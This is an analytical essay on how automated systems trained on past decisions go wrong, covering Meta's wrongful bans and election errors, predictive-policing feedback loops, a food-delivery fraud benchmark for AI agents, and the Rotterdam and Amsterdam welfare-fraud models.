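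Making 13% fewer errors would spare many people a wrongful removal, but the average doesn't show how many of the errors were wrongful bans, or whether the models can recognise their own mistakes on appeal. Suppose human reviewers wrongly ban 1,000 people, all of them appeal, and a fresh reviewer wrongly upholds 20% of the bans, leaving 200 people banned. A model with 13% fewer errors wrongly bans 870. If the same model hears their appeals and upholds half of the bans, 435 people stay banned. In this example, the model leaves more people wrongly banned than the human reviewers do if it upholds more than about 23% of its mistakes.

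In March, Meta said that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but many commenters told the Board that their appeals seemed fully automated. Both statements could be true if many users never reach the final stage, or if the person at that stage merely approves a machine's decision. Publishing how often each stage reverses a ban would help settle the question.

### Wrongful bans reported in July 2026

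In July, the New York Times reported on several people who had lost their accounts, and *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their stories. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not ask for another review. Nothing in the summary suggests earlier strikes or a linked account, so this looks like a fresh mistake that was very hard to appeal.

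Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted the material, Meta may have judged the posts correctly but blamed the wrong person. That would also be a new mistake, not one carried over from an earlier flag, but it shows how a judgment about a post can become an accusation against the account's owner. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

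A third case comes closer to showing an earlier flag leading to a later ban. Meta restored an influencer's account, banned it again days later, citing copyright, and then restored it once more. An old flag might have survived the first reversal and contributed to the second ban, but a new mistake about copyright would produce the same sequence.

These cases are also poor evidence about the language models. Meta's spokesman said the company's older tools had made all five bans the newspaper raised. If so, the cases show what users faced under the system Meta was replacing.

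In September, a Toronto woman similarly complained that Meta had permanently closed her Facebook and Instagram accounts without warning and left her with only AI chatbots to talk to, according to CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). Her complaint is about the lack of a human appeal and does not establish what caused the ban.

### Errors during the autumn elections

Mistakes mattered more in October, when Brazil was voting and the United States was about to vote. On October 10, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to Brazil's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts, and cited an automatic translation that turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president". Folha de S. Paulo, a Brazilian newspaper, reported that Meta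 staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

On October 15, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later it found the company's response insufficient and gave it 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. Meta denied unequal treatment, blamed technical errors and listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. The electoral prosecutor's office replied that Meta had not fully complied, and that errors that varied by candidate undermined its explanation. Lula won the runoff on October 25. By early November, when Wallace reported on the case, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

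The mistranslation was a new error, since a translation tool can misread a comment without relying on past flags. The restrictions on sharing could have come from an old mark on Lula's accounts or from a fault unrelated to his record, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, in the middle of a national day of action. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and the organisers could not post until after 5 p.m., more than three hours after the suspension. Meta first blamed very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). Meta then said its security systems had detected a tool based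 on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts.

Both of Meta's explanations concern how the account was behaving at the time, which would make this a new mistake. But Meta changed its explanation, which is a reason for caution about both versions. Legum also places the suspension in a series of errors that affected Trump's critics, including Albanian protesters whose accounts Meta said it had disabled by mistake. Establishing bias would require comparing these with errors that affected Trump's supporters. In Brazil, the campaign of Bolsonaro, whom Trump preferred, said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

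Ten days after the No Kings suspension, Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, lost an Instagram account called "Latinos Con Angie" while her campaign was posting from a rally. Meta later blamed its automated systems. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the notice cited the rules on account integrity. Those rules cover linked and replacement accounts, so an earlier verdict on another account could have led to the suspension, but nobody has shown that one did. The rules also cover an account's own behaviour, and the notice didn't specify which rule Meta had applied. The account was back by the next morning, six days before the election. The notice had given Nixon until April 25, 2027 to appeal.

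## Two simulations with known truth: police patrols and courier theft

When Meta bans an account, outsiders usually can't tell whether the ban is based on an old mistake, because they don't know what the owner did. In a simulation, researchers decide in advance where crimes happen or who is stealing. They give an automated system only the records a real one would have, then compare its decisions with the truth. Two such simulations, one of police patrols and one of theft by food-delivery couriers, let researchers count mistakes that a real institution might never discover.

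### Patrols that follow earlier finds

Predictive policing uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) modelled it with an urn, an imaginary container of coloured balls that mathematicians use to study processes in which past outcomes affect later ones.

Each ball in the urn stands for a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send their only officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The model works properly if a district with 30% of the crime ends up with 30% of the patrols.

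The officer in this model has no prejudices and finds crime at the true rate in both districts. The records still go wrong because the police learn nothing about the district the officer didn't visit, a form of the selective labels problem.

If both districts have the same crime rate, A's share of the balls stays the same on average, so nothing pulls it back to 50% after a run of early finds in one district. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share less, and the share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose shape depends on how many balls of each colour the urn had at the start. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, the final share will usually be between about 39% and 61%. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more often, A's final share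 will average 60%. If the officer instead chose a district by tossing a fair coin every day, the records would gradually show that the two rates were equal.

When the rates differ, the share no longer settles between the two extremes. Let *x* be A's share of the balls, and let *a* and *b* be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to A or B. On an average day, A gains *xa* balls and B gains (1 − *x*)*b*. A's share rises if A gains more than its current share of the new balls, and the difference between the two is:

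*xa* − *x*[*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*] = *x*(1 − *x*)(*a* − *b*)

This is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1, meaning one district has every ball. Otherwise, the share tends to move towards the district with more crime, even after it passes the correct division. Ensign and colleagues proved that the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference.

They give the example of rates of 10% in A and 11% in B. B has 11/21 of the crime, so it should get 52.4% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets 100%. The two piles of balls grow like savings accounts with slightly different interest rates. Each time A's pile grows tenfold, B's grows by a factor of 10^1.1, or about 12.6. If each district starts with ten balls, the average path, ignoring luck, looks like this:

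| Patrols so far | Balls for A | Balls for B | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 126 | 56% |
| 24,000 | 1,000 | 1,585 | 61% |
| 281,000 | 10,000 | 19,953 | 67% |
| 3.2 trillion | 35 billion | 314 billion | 90% |

The proof concerns the very long run, which is too far away to matter when the rates are this close. At 100 patrols a day, B's share would take almost eight years to reach 67% and nearly 90 million years to reach 90%. Early luck and the starting records would matter much more than the difference in crime. With rates of 10% and 20%, however, B's share would pass 90% after about 4,800 patrols, though the correct share is 67%.

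### Reported crimes and the correction

Police records also include crimes that residents report. Ensign and colleagues distinguish these "reported" incidents from the "discovered" incidents that officers find on patrol. Residents can report crimes from a district where no officer is patrolling, so their reports give the police information that doesn't depend on the police's earlier choices.

Accurate reports greatly reduce the error. If the police give reported and discovered incidents equal weight in the 10% and 11% example, B's final share under the formula is 53.6%, only about one percentage point too high. But this assumes that residents of both districts report crime at the true rate. If residents of A distrusted the police and reported only half the crimes there, B would get 11/16 of the patrols, or 69%, based on reports alone.

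*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others that found this problem. Districts where victims reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had.

A simple correction for discovered incidents is for the police to draw a second ball after the officer finds a crime, and record the find only if this ball is a different colour from the first. They therefore discard most finds from a district they patrol often and keep most from a district they rarely visit.

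Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 go to B, and both have a crime rate of 10%. The officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, which makes A look nine times worse. The correction keeps 10% of the crimes found in A and 90% of those found in B, so the police add nine balls for each district. The correction also works when the crime rates, *a* and *b*, differ. If *x* is the share of patrols sent to A, each patrol adds a ball for A with probability *xa*(1 − *x*) and a ball for B with probability (1 − *x*)*bx*, so the new balls arrive in the ratio *a* to *b*, whatever *x* is.

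The drawback is that the police throw away 82 of their 100 finds. They could keep them all and weight them instead, dividing A's 90 finds by 0.9 and B's 10 finds by 0.1 to get 100 for each. Survey statisticians have used this kind of weighting since the 1950s. Either way, the police need to know which finds came from patrols and how often they patrolled each district. They also have to keep visiting both districts, because weighting can't correct for a district with no finds.

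### The Oakland simulation

Ensign and colleagues then tried the model with data on Oakland, California, from a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Lum and Isaac had tested how PredPol, a widely used predictive policing program, would direct officers looking for drug crime. PredPol adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk in the same area.

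Lum and Isaac gave the algorithm police records from 2010 and compared its predictions with estimates of where drug users lived, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, even though surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates, as the news organisation The Markup (2021) points out.

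People don't always commit drug crimes near home, so these estimates could be wrong about where the crimes happened. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback loop doesn't depend on these estimates, because even representative records would become unrepresentative once officers followed the algorithm.

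Ensign and colleagues compared the Oakland district with the most recorded drug incidents (609) to the runner-up (379) and to a randomly chosen district (7). They used these counts as the starting balls, and estimated drug incidents per day (3.69, 2.82 and 2.36) as the true crime rates. The busiest district had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one, but less than 1.6 times as many estimated incidents per day.

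| Busiest district's share of patrols | Against the runner-up | Against the random district |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, from police records | 62% | 99% |
| Correct share | 57% | 61% |
| Final share, discovered incidents only | 100% | 100% |
| Final share, discovered and reported incidents | 60% | 66% |
| Final share with the correction | about 57% | about 61% |

The 60% and 66% come from applying their formula to these rates, with equal weight for discovered and reported incidents. The other final shares come from 1,000 runs of 1,000 simulated days, in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day because PredPol also drops old crimes. Dropping old data sooner can make the loop more dangerous, since each recent discovery then has more weight. If the urn uses only discovered incidents and loses its last ball for a district, the police never go back there.

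The researchers also ran PredPol's prediction model on the two pairs of districts, training it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Over 300 simulated years, its allocations varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the correct shares. Mixing in reported incidents did not prevent this on its own. With the correction, the allocations were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares.

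FRA, the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, ran a similar test in which crime was equally common everywhere but the first records were biased. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, reports that a simple probabilistic model preserved the original bias, much as the urn does on average when crime rates are equal. A machine-learning model sent all the police to one district after 40 weeks.

Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail if officers' finds and residents' reports don't follow the true crime rates. Suppose officers in A stop and search many more people per patrol than officers in B. The correction accounts for how often officers visit A, but not for how many people they stop and search on each visit.

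### Evidence from real cities

The urn leaves out deterrence, an important purpose of patrols. Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) studied this effect in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. PredPol divided the jurisdiction into 500-by-500-foot squares and selected which ones officers should patrol on each shift. In November 2019, the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes PredPol used for its predictions. Officers then received a new map, but the software kept calculating the old one in the background. Jabri could therefore compare squares that the old map selected while officers were using it with similar squares that it selected after the change.

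Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares. The evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased was weaker. The direction of the feedback therefore depends on the kind of crime. If patrols prevent car thefts, fewer thefts enter the records and the next prediction falls, so the loop is balancing. If officers mainly find traffic offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded, and those records feed the software, the loop is reinforcing.

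Jabri also found that patrols widened racial disparities in arrests. For serious violent crime, this was because arrests of white people fell.

A randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions was more reassuring about race. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared days when an algorithm chose 20 small areas for patrols with days when a human analyst chose them, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested. Arrests in the chosen areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%. The Markup attributes the research to PredPol's founders, who had an obvious interest in the result.

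The trial doesn't test the urn's loop very well. The algorithm learned from burglaries and car crimes, which mostly came from public reports, so the extra arrests didn't feed back into its predictions. The two kinds of day also alternated within the same divisions, so any slow distortion of the records would probably have affected both. And if the analysts' choices were already biased, an equally biased algorithm would have passed. Brantingham and colleagues warn against assuming the same result for systems that use arrests or crimes where officers have more discretion.

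The Markup examined 5.9 million real PredPol predictions for 38 police agencies. The predictions fell most heavily on neighbourhoods with large Black, Latino and low-income populations, in line with existing arrest patterns. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would software that simply copied old records. In the 11 agencies that supplied arrest data, the arrest rate in a predicted area was the same on days with and without a prediction. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop through arrests, although officers may just have ignored the software. Almost every agency refused to release data on how officers responded.

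Feedback loops can also form without sophisticated software. Semsar and colleagues used crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places where recorded crimes cluster. They simulated 300 days under eight sets of conditions, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. Both approaches developed biases through feedback.

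On average over the whole period, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police share in five. But by the last day, a hot-spot map built from a longer crime history was the most accurate in six. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol was fairer in the short term but amplified bias faster, so it could become worse over a longer period. One measure, though, the racial gap in police share, changed fastest in most settings under a hot-spot map that used only a month of records. In some settings the bias sent too many patrols to white neighbourhoods, so it does not always run in the direction seen in Oakland.

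The Baltimore simulation is more realistic than the urn, but its ground truth is less certain. Semsar and colleagues had to treat the crimes in the police data as the real ones, so their ground truth omits any crime the police never learned about.

### A risk engine that missed most of the thieves

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) contains 210 tasks for AI agents that analyse business data, set in an invented food-delivery company in New York with 81 million orders in 2024. Because the company is simulated, the benchmark can use a complete list of who committed fraud to grade the agents' decisions. The agents can search 235 tables of company records, but they can't see that list.

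One task concerns couriers who steal orders. The company's risk engine, an automated system that looks for fraud, issued first warnings to 659 couriers in the first half of the year. It later deactivated some of them and left the others alone.

| Risk engine's decision | Thieves | Not thieves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivated | 199 | 4 | 203 |
| Left alone | 254 | 202 | 456 |
| Total | 453 | 206 | 659 |

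Of the 203 couriers the engine deactivated, 199 were thieves, a precision of 98%, so a deactivation was excellent evidence of theft. But the engine caught only 44% of the 453 thieves, so being left alone was very weak evidence of honesty. Among all the couriers with warnings, 69% were thieves. Among those the engine left alone, 56% still were, so labelling them "honest" would be wrong more often than right.

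A real company that investigated only the 203 deactivated couriers would confirm that nearly all of them had stolen orders, but would learn nothing about the other 254 thieves.

### An AUC of .932 and no thieves caught

The agent had to review 308 other couriers, who had received their first warning in the second half of the year and were still active, and deactivate those who were stealing orders. The answer key contained 78 targets. The longer version of the instructions explained how the theft worked and what it cost, and said that the engine's treatment of couriers in the first half of the year showed what thieves and unlucky couriers looked like.

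GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, followed this advice. It labelled couriers from the first half of the year as thieves if the engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft, and as honest otherwise. It then built several statistical models, added information about delivery routes, and tested its predictions on a later period held back from training.

On that test, Astra reached an AUC (area under the curve) of .932. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Astra would therefore rank a courier labeled "thief" above one labeled "honest" about 93% of the time.

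After applying further rules about costs and eligibility, Astra deactivated one courier, who was not a target, and caught none of the 78. In its notes, it described the labels as proxies and not independent proof of intent, but it had relied on them.

A simpler invented model helps explain how a high AUC can go with such a bad result. Suppose a model copies the risk engine perfectly, giving 1 to every courier the engine deactivated and 0 to everyone else. Its AUC is 1 against the engine's decisions but only 0.71 against the truth for the same 659 couriers, because it gives most thieves the same score as the honest couriers. If the company then uses it to find the thieves among the 456 couriers the engine left alone, everyone gets a 0 and the AUC falls to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

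Astra's model was more complicated than this copy, but it faced the same problem. Every courier in the new group had already escaped deactivation, so the thieves among them were the sort the engine tended to miss. Many similar thieves appeared in Astra's training data as honest couriers. Testing on a later period helps check that a model hasn't merely memorised its training data, but it couldn't expose this mistake because the later labels contained it too.

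### The shorter instructions

In another version of the task, the instructions left out the description of the theft, its costs and the advice about the engine's earlier decisions. Astra then compared evidence of where deliveries had ended up with the buildings customers had ordered them to. It deactivated 65 couriers, none of them innocent. Forty were among the 78 targets, and the other 25 were "neutral", the benchmark's term for couriers who had done something wrong but not what the task asked about.

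The same change helped most of the other agents. Tomitsuka and colleagues tested 14 models at various levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 47 settings. The mean score was 8.8 out of 100 with the longer instructions and 32.0 with the shorter ones. Scores improved in 37 settings, fell in six and stayed the same in four. A score of 0 means an agent's bans saved the company no more money than banning nobody or banning everybody, whichever was cheaper.

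The two versions differ in three places, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the inherited labels. Tomitsuka and colleagues say it shows how the wording of a prompt can steer models, not that models choose poor labels without encouragement. The experiment also doesn't show that statistical models are worse than simple rules. Each version ran only once in each setting, always in the same simulated world.

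Still, extra instructions can help. In another Argo-Bench task, which asked agents where to cut courier bonuses, explaining the purpose of the bonuses and mentioning a useful experiment in the data raised the mean score from 18.5 to 61.7. The advice about old decisions is therefore a plausible reason for the poor results in the courier-theft task, especially since Astra used those decisions as its labels. Removing only that advice would test this explanation directly.

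Looking at fresh evidence can also harm innocent people. In a different task, agents had to find restaurants that colluded with regular customers to claim false refunds. Some honest restaurants had similar refund patterns because they were careless with orders and had loyal customers who complained. In 11 of 16 runs on the broadest searches, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra froze payments to all ten guilty groups but also to between 50 and 71 innocent restaurants. In the best runs, the agents looked more closely at how often the same customers claimed refunds over the year.

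Before using a model like Astra's, a company should therefore test it on cases the old system left alone, with labels from a new investigation. Even a small random audit would have exposed the problem in the courier data. If investigators had fully checked 20 of the 456 couriers the engine left alone, they would have found, on average, about 11 thieves.

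## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: welfare models trained on past investigations

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The model learned from the results of earlier investigations, much as GPT-6 Astra learned from the courier company's deactivations. Rotterdam also had random checks for comparison, which Astra lacked. These checks found irregularities in about 21% of cases, while about half the people in the model's training data were labeled as having one. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model from similar records and abandoned it after a live test in 2023.

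### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam received welfare. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the version of the model that the city used in 2020 and 2021. It used 315 pieces of information about each person, such as age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' opinions, including comments on physical appearance. The model calculated a score between 0 and 1 by combining 500 small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

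Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients by score and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of the highest-scoring people. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Hundreds of people with high scores lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* (2021).

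The score alone didn't end anyone's benefits. According to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, an income consultant investigated each case in the same way, however the city had picked it. The city then used the results as labels, building a new model every year to include the latest investigations. The register lists the model as out of use since the start of 2022.

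Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city government's own report on the project, estimates that 3,000 investigations of high scorers would save about €2 million a year. The city also wanted to bother fewer people who followed the rules. Until then, staff had chosen many cases by filtering spreadsheets by hand, using criteria the project team couldn't reproduce.

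In Rotterdam, the labels came from decisions by frontline staff, yet *The Digital Welfare State* (Kersing, 2026) describes a wider belief that data would avoid the biases of such staff.

### What counted as a positive label

Rotterdam wanted to predict irregularities, meaning cases where someone received more benefit than they were entitled to, rather than deliberate fraud, because its records couldn't always establish intent. A past case got a positive label if the investigation led to a repayment claim or to the benefit being stopped or changed. As written, the rule covered any change, not only reductions.

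The label did not distinguish mistakes from fraud, so someone who forgot to report a small change in income could get the same label as someone who hid a job. In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), its answers to the city council, Gemeente Rotterdam argued that these re-examinations were not fraud investigations and mostly found mistakes that needed correcting. That may well be accurate, but the city had named the project "benefit fraud analytics".

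The records also contained errors, so staff had to check some outcomes against the letters the city had sent. An early version of the model linked living in Suriname or Breda to irregularities. Investigators had probably discovered those addresses and entered them afterwards, so the model was using information from an investigation to predict its result. The team fixed this by reconstructing what the city had known just before each investigation.

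*Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) describes a similar danger in another Dutch welfare model, because a person's recorded income falls once the authorities stop their benefit. That model labelled everyone who faced no repayment claim as lawful, including people nobody had investigated. Rotterdam at least trained its model only on people it had investigated.

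During early development, the team handled repeat investigations in a questionable way. If the city had investigated someone several times, the team used the first investigation that found an irregularity to label them. Suppose every investigation has a 20% chance of finding one, whoever the person is. Someone investigated once has a 20% chance of a positive label, but someone investigated three times has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). A history of investigations could then look like a sign of irregularity even if it wasn't.

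### Who was in the training data

Before the model, nearly all investigations began with a signal, such as a tip from a resident. Others followed a theme, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Some cases also came from random samples and, later, from the model. The version the city tested in 2017 was trained on nearly 26,000 investigations, while Lighthouse's figures imply that the final version was trained on data about roughly 12,700 people.

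The excess of positive labels overall did limited harm in Rotterdam because the city used the scores only to rank people. Differences in how it selected each group for investigation were more serious. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women have irregularities. If the city investigates men at random but women only after reliable tips, it might find irregularities in 20% of the men and 50% of the women it investigates. A model trained on these results would rank women as riskier, even if every label were correct.

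The shortage of young people in the training data was a particular problem because age was the most important input in the final model, and younger people got higher scores. The data contained only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set of the same size would have had about 880.

### How well the score predicted

In 2017, the city ran a careful test. It investigated 151 people drawn at random from the 1,000 highest scorers and 101 drawn at random from all recipients. The investigators didn't know who belonged to which group, which should have prevented anchoring on the score. The city's report compares the results with those of earlier selections:

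| Selection | People investigated | Benefit ended | Repayment claimed | Either result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers, 2017 | 151 | 22.5% | 23.8% | 40.4% |
| Random group, 2017 | 101 | 8.9% | 24.8% | 30.7% |
| Earlier random sample | 771 | 12.6% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Earlier profile: men living alone | 3,957 | 18.8% | 10.9% | 27.2% |
| Earlier profile: men living with others | 2,401 | 23.5% | 8.0% | 25.8% |

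The high scorers lost their benefits more often than the random group, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall gap, 40% against 31%, is less certain, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight even if the score were useless.

The model also seems to beat the older profiles, but so does the random group, so part of the apparent improvement did not come from the score. Repayment claims among randomly chosen people had almost doubled since the earlier sample. The project team thought investigators might have changed how they decided cases. If so, the same behaviour could have received different labels in different years, and the model would have been trained on both as if they were correct.

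According to internal documents that Lighthouse obtained, the city found its model only 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means 50% more irregularities per investigation, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 instead of 210. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed another of the city's accuracy measures for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the gain was real, since the city had to choose its cases somehow. Still, about 685 of those 1,000 people would be investigated without any irregularity being found.

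### Which groups scored higher

Lighthouse copied the training records and changed one characteristic at a time. For example, it made everybody a man in one copy and a woman in another. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the high-risk range, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When Lighthouse combined several characteristics, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to do so as a single Dutch man. Parents and people with money problems also tended to score higher.

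These tests show what raised the scores, but not whether the higher scores were wrong, because Lighthouse didn't have the labels and couldn't check how often investigators found irregularities in each group. The pattern also varied between versions of the model. In the 2017 test, women made up 44% of the high scorers, although they were 53% of all recipients.

After criticism, the city removed some inputs. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of a 2021 list in which the city dropped sex and several language measures but kept age and number of children. According to the register, the model didn't process age, but the list contradicts this. Removing an input stops a model from using it directly but doesn't change the old labels. Other inputs may also stand in for the missing one. Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's court of audit,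 illustrates this risk with low literacy in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie*.

### A feedback loop that nobody measured

The city added the results of random checks, themed investigations and investigations the model had selected to the training data. Each model therefore influenced the data used to train the next, which made a feedback loop possible.

Earlier suspicion also affected the score directly. All 151 high scorers in the 2017 test already had an entry in the city's fraud records, compared with 41% of all recipients. An entry could be anything from a single report to a full investigation. For 88% of the high scorers, the records included a "negative" investigation, which apparently means one that found nothing.

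The project team suspected that investigators had dropped some of these cases for lack of leads even though something was wrong. The team may have been right, but this meant someone the city had investigated and cleared could look more suspicious than someone it had never investigated. The team warned that people would struggle to escape the stigma, that overlooked groups would stay overlooked, and that a self-reinforcing loop could develop. It suggested separate models for repeat offenders and for people who had never committed fraud.

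Several other important inputs recorded the city's own activity, such as the number of appointments a person had in the past year. The team asked whether people who had more contact with the city were more likely to commit fraud or only more likely to get caught.

Any feedback loop in Rotterdam was probably weaker than the one in the police simulation, where only discovered crimes added balls to the urn. Rotterdam's model also learned from investigations that found nothing. If the city investigates one group ten times as often, it gets ten times as many of both positive and negative labels, so the share that are positive needn't change. The early rule for repeat investigations weakened this protection, because a later positive result could replace a clearance. The random checks, and a practice of skipping recently investigated people, would have helped limit a loop.

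Nobody has published a measurement of the loop. Lighthouse describes it as a risk, and van Schie and colleagues argue that it is unclear how much such a model reflects everyone who commits fraud and how much it reflects the past focus of investigators. The city could have measured this by training each year's model twice, with and without the cases that earlier models had picked, and comparing the scores that the two versions gave the same random group of recipients. Comparing models from different years wouldn't be enough, because the city changed the inputs four times.

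Rotterdam also worked on a successor but stopped. It couldn't rule out that information such as language skills would lead to discrimination.

### Amsterdam's fairer model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. It screened new welfare applications, not existing recipients. More than half of the city's investigations into applications found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

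Amsterdam's Smart Check used only 15 inputs and left out sex, nationality and age. Its labels came from 3,400 past investigations and recorded whether each case had been judged "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports found in a second investigation that the city admitted this judgment was subjective. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

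Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The caseworkers' mistakes more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

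The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. One set of results for the original model shows how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

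The model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch applicants, but its flags on non-Dutch applicants were also more often correct. All the figures except those in the first row depend on somebody's judgment about which applications deserved investigation.

### What reweighting can repair

To correct the bias, Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labeled positive, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse among cases labeled negative.

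Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them with positive labels, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 with positive labels. The city can give each positive Western case a weight of 1.25 and each positive non-Western case a weight of 0.83, and swap these weights for the negative cases. Both groups then have a weighted positive rate of 50%.

Whether this helps depends on why the original rates differed. Perhaps 40 people in each group deserved investigation, and caseworkers misjudged another 20 non-Western applicants. The weights then reduce the influence of the 20 wrong labels and the 40 correct ones equally, so a third of the group's positive labels are still wrong, and the model can still learn to suspect people who resemble those 20 applicants. Or perhaps all 60 labels were correct, and the weights hide a real difference. The records look identical in both cases, so no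 choice of weights can show which is true.

*How to be fair?* (2024) separates label bias, where labels don't properly reflect what a model should predict, from selection bias, where the data over- or under-represents some groups. Weighting can correct selection bias under the same conditions as for police patrols, but correcting label bias requires new evidence about the cases. For instance, a city could have a second investigator decide a random sample of old cases without seeing the first results.

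Doubtful labels can also distort the fairness test. Suppose a model flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 flags in each group are wrong. Investigators recognise all 40 mistakes in the first group but only 30 in the second, where they wrongly confirm the flags of ten innocent people. The city would count fewer false positives in the second group and conclude that the model favours it. If the city then corrected this apparent imbalance, it might send even more innocent people from the second group to the investigators who misjudge them.

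### The live pilot

In the test on older applications, reweighting seemed to work. The model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In 2023, the city ran it on nearly 1,600 live applications.

The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. Lighthouse found that reweighting had also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked.

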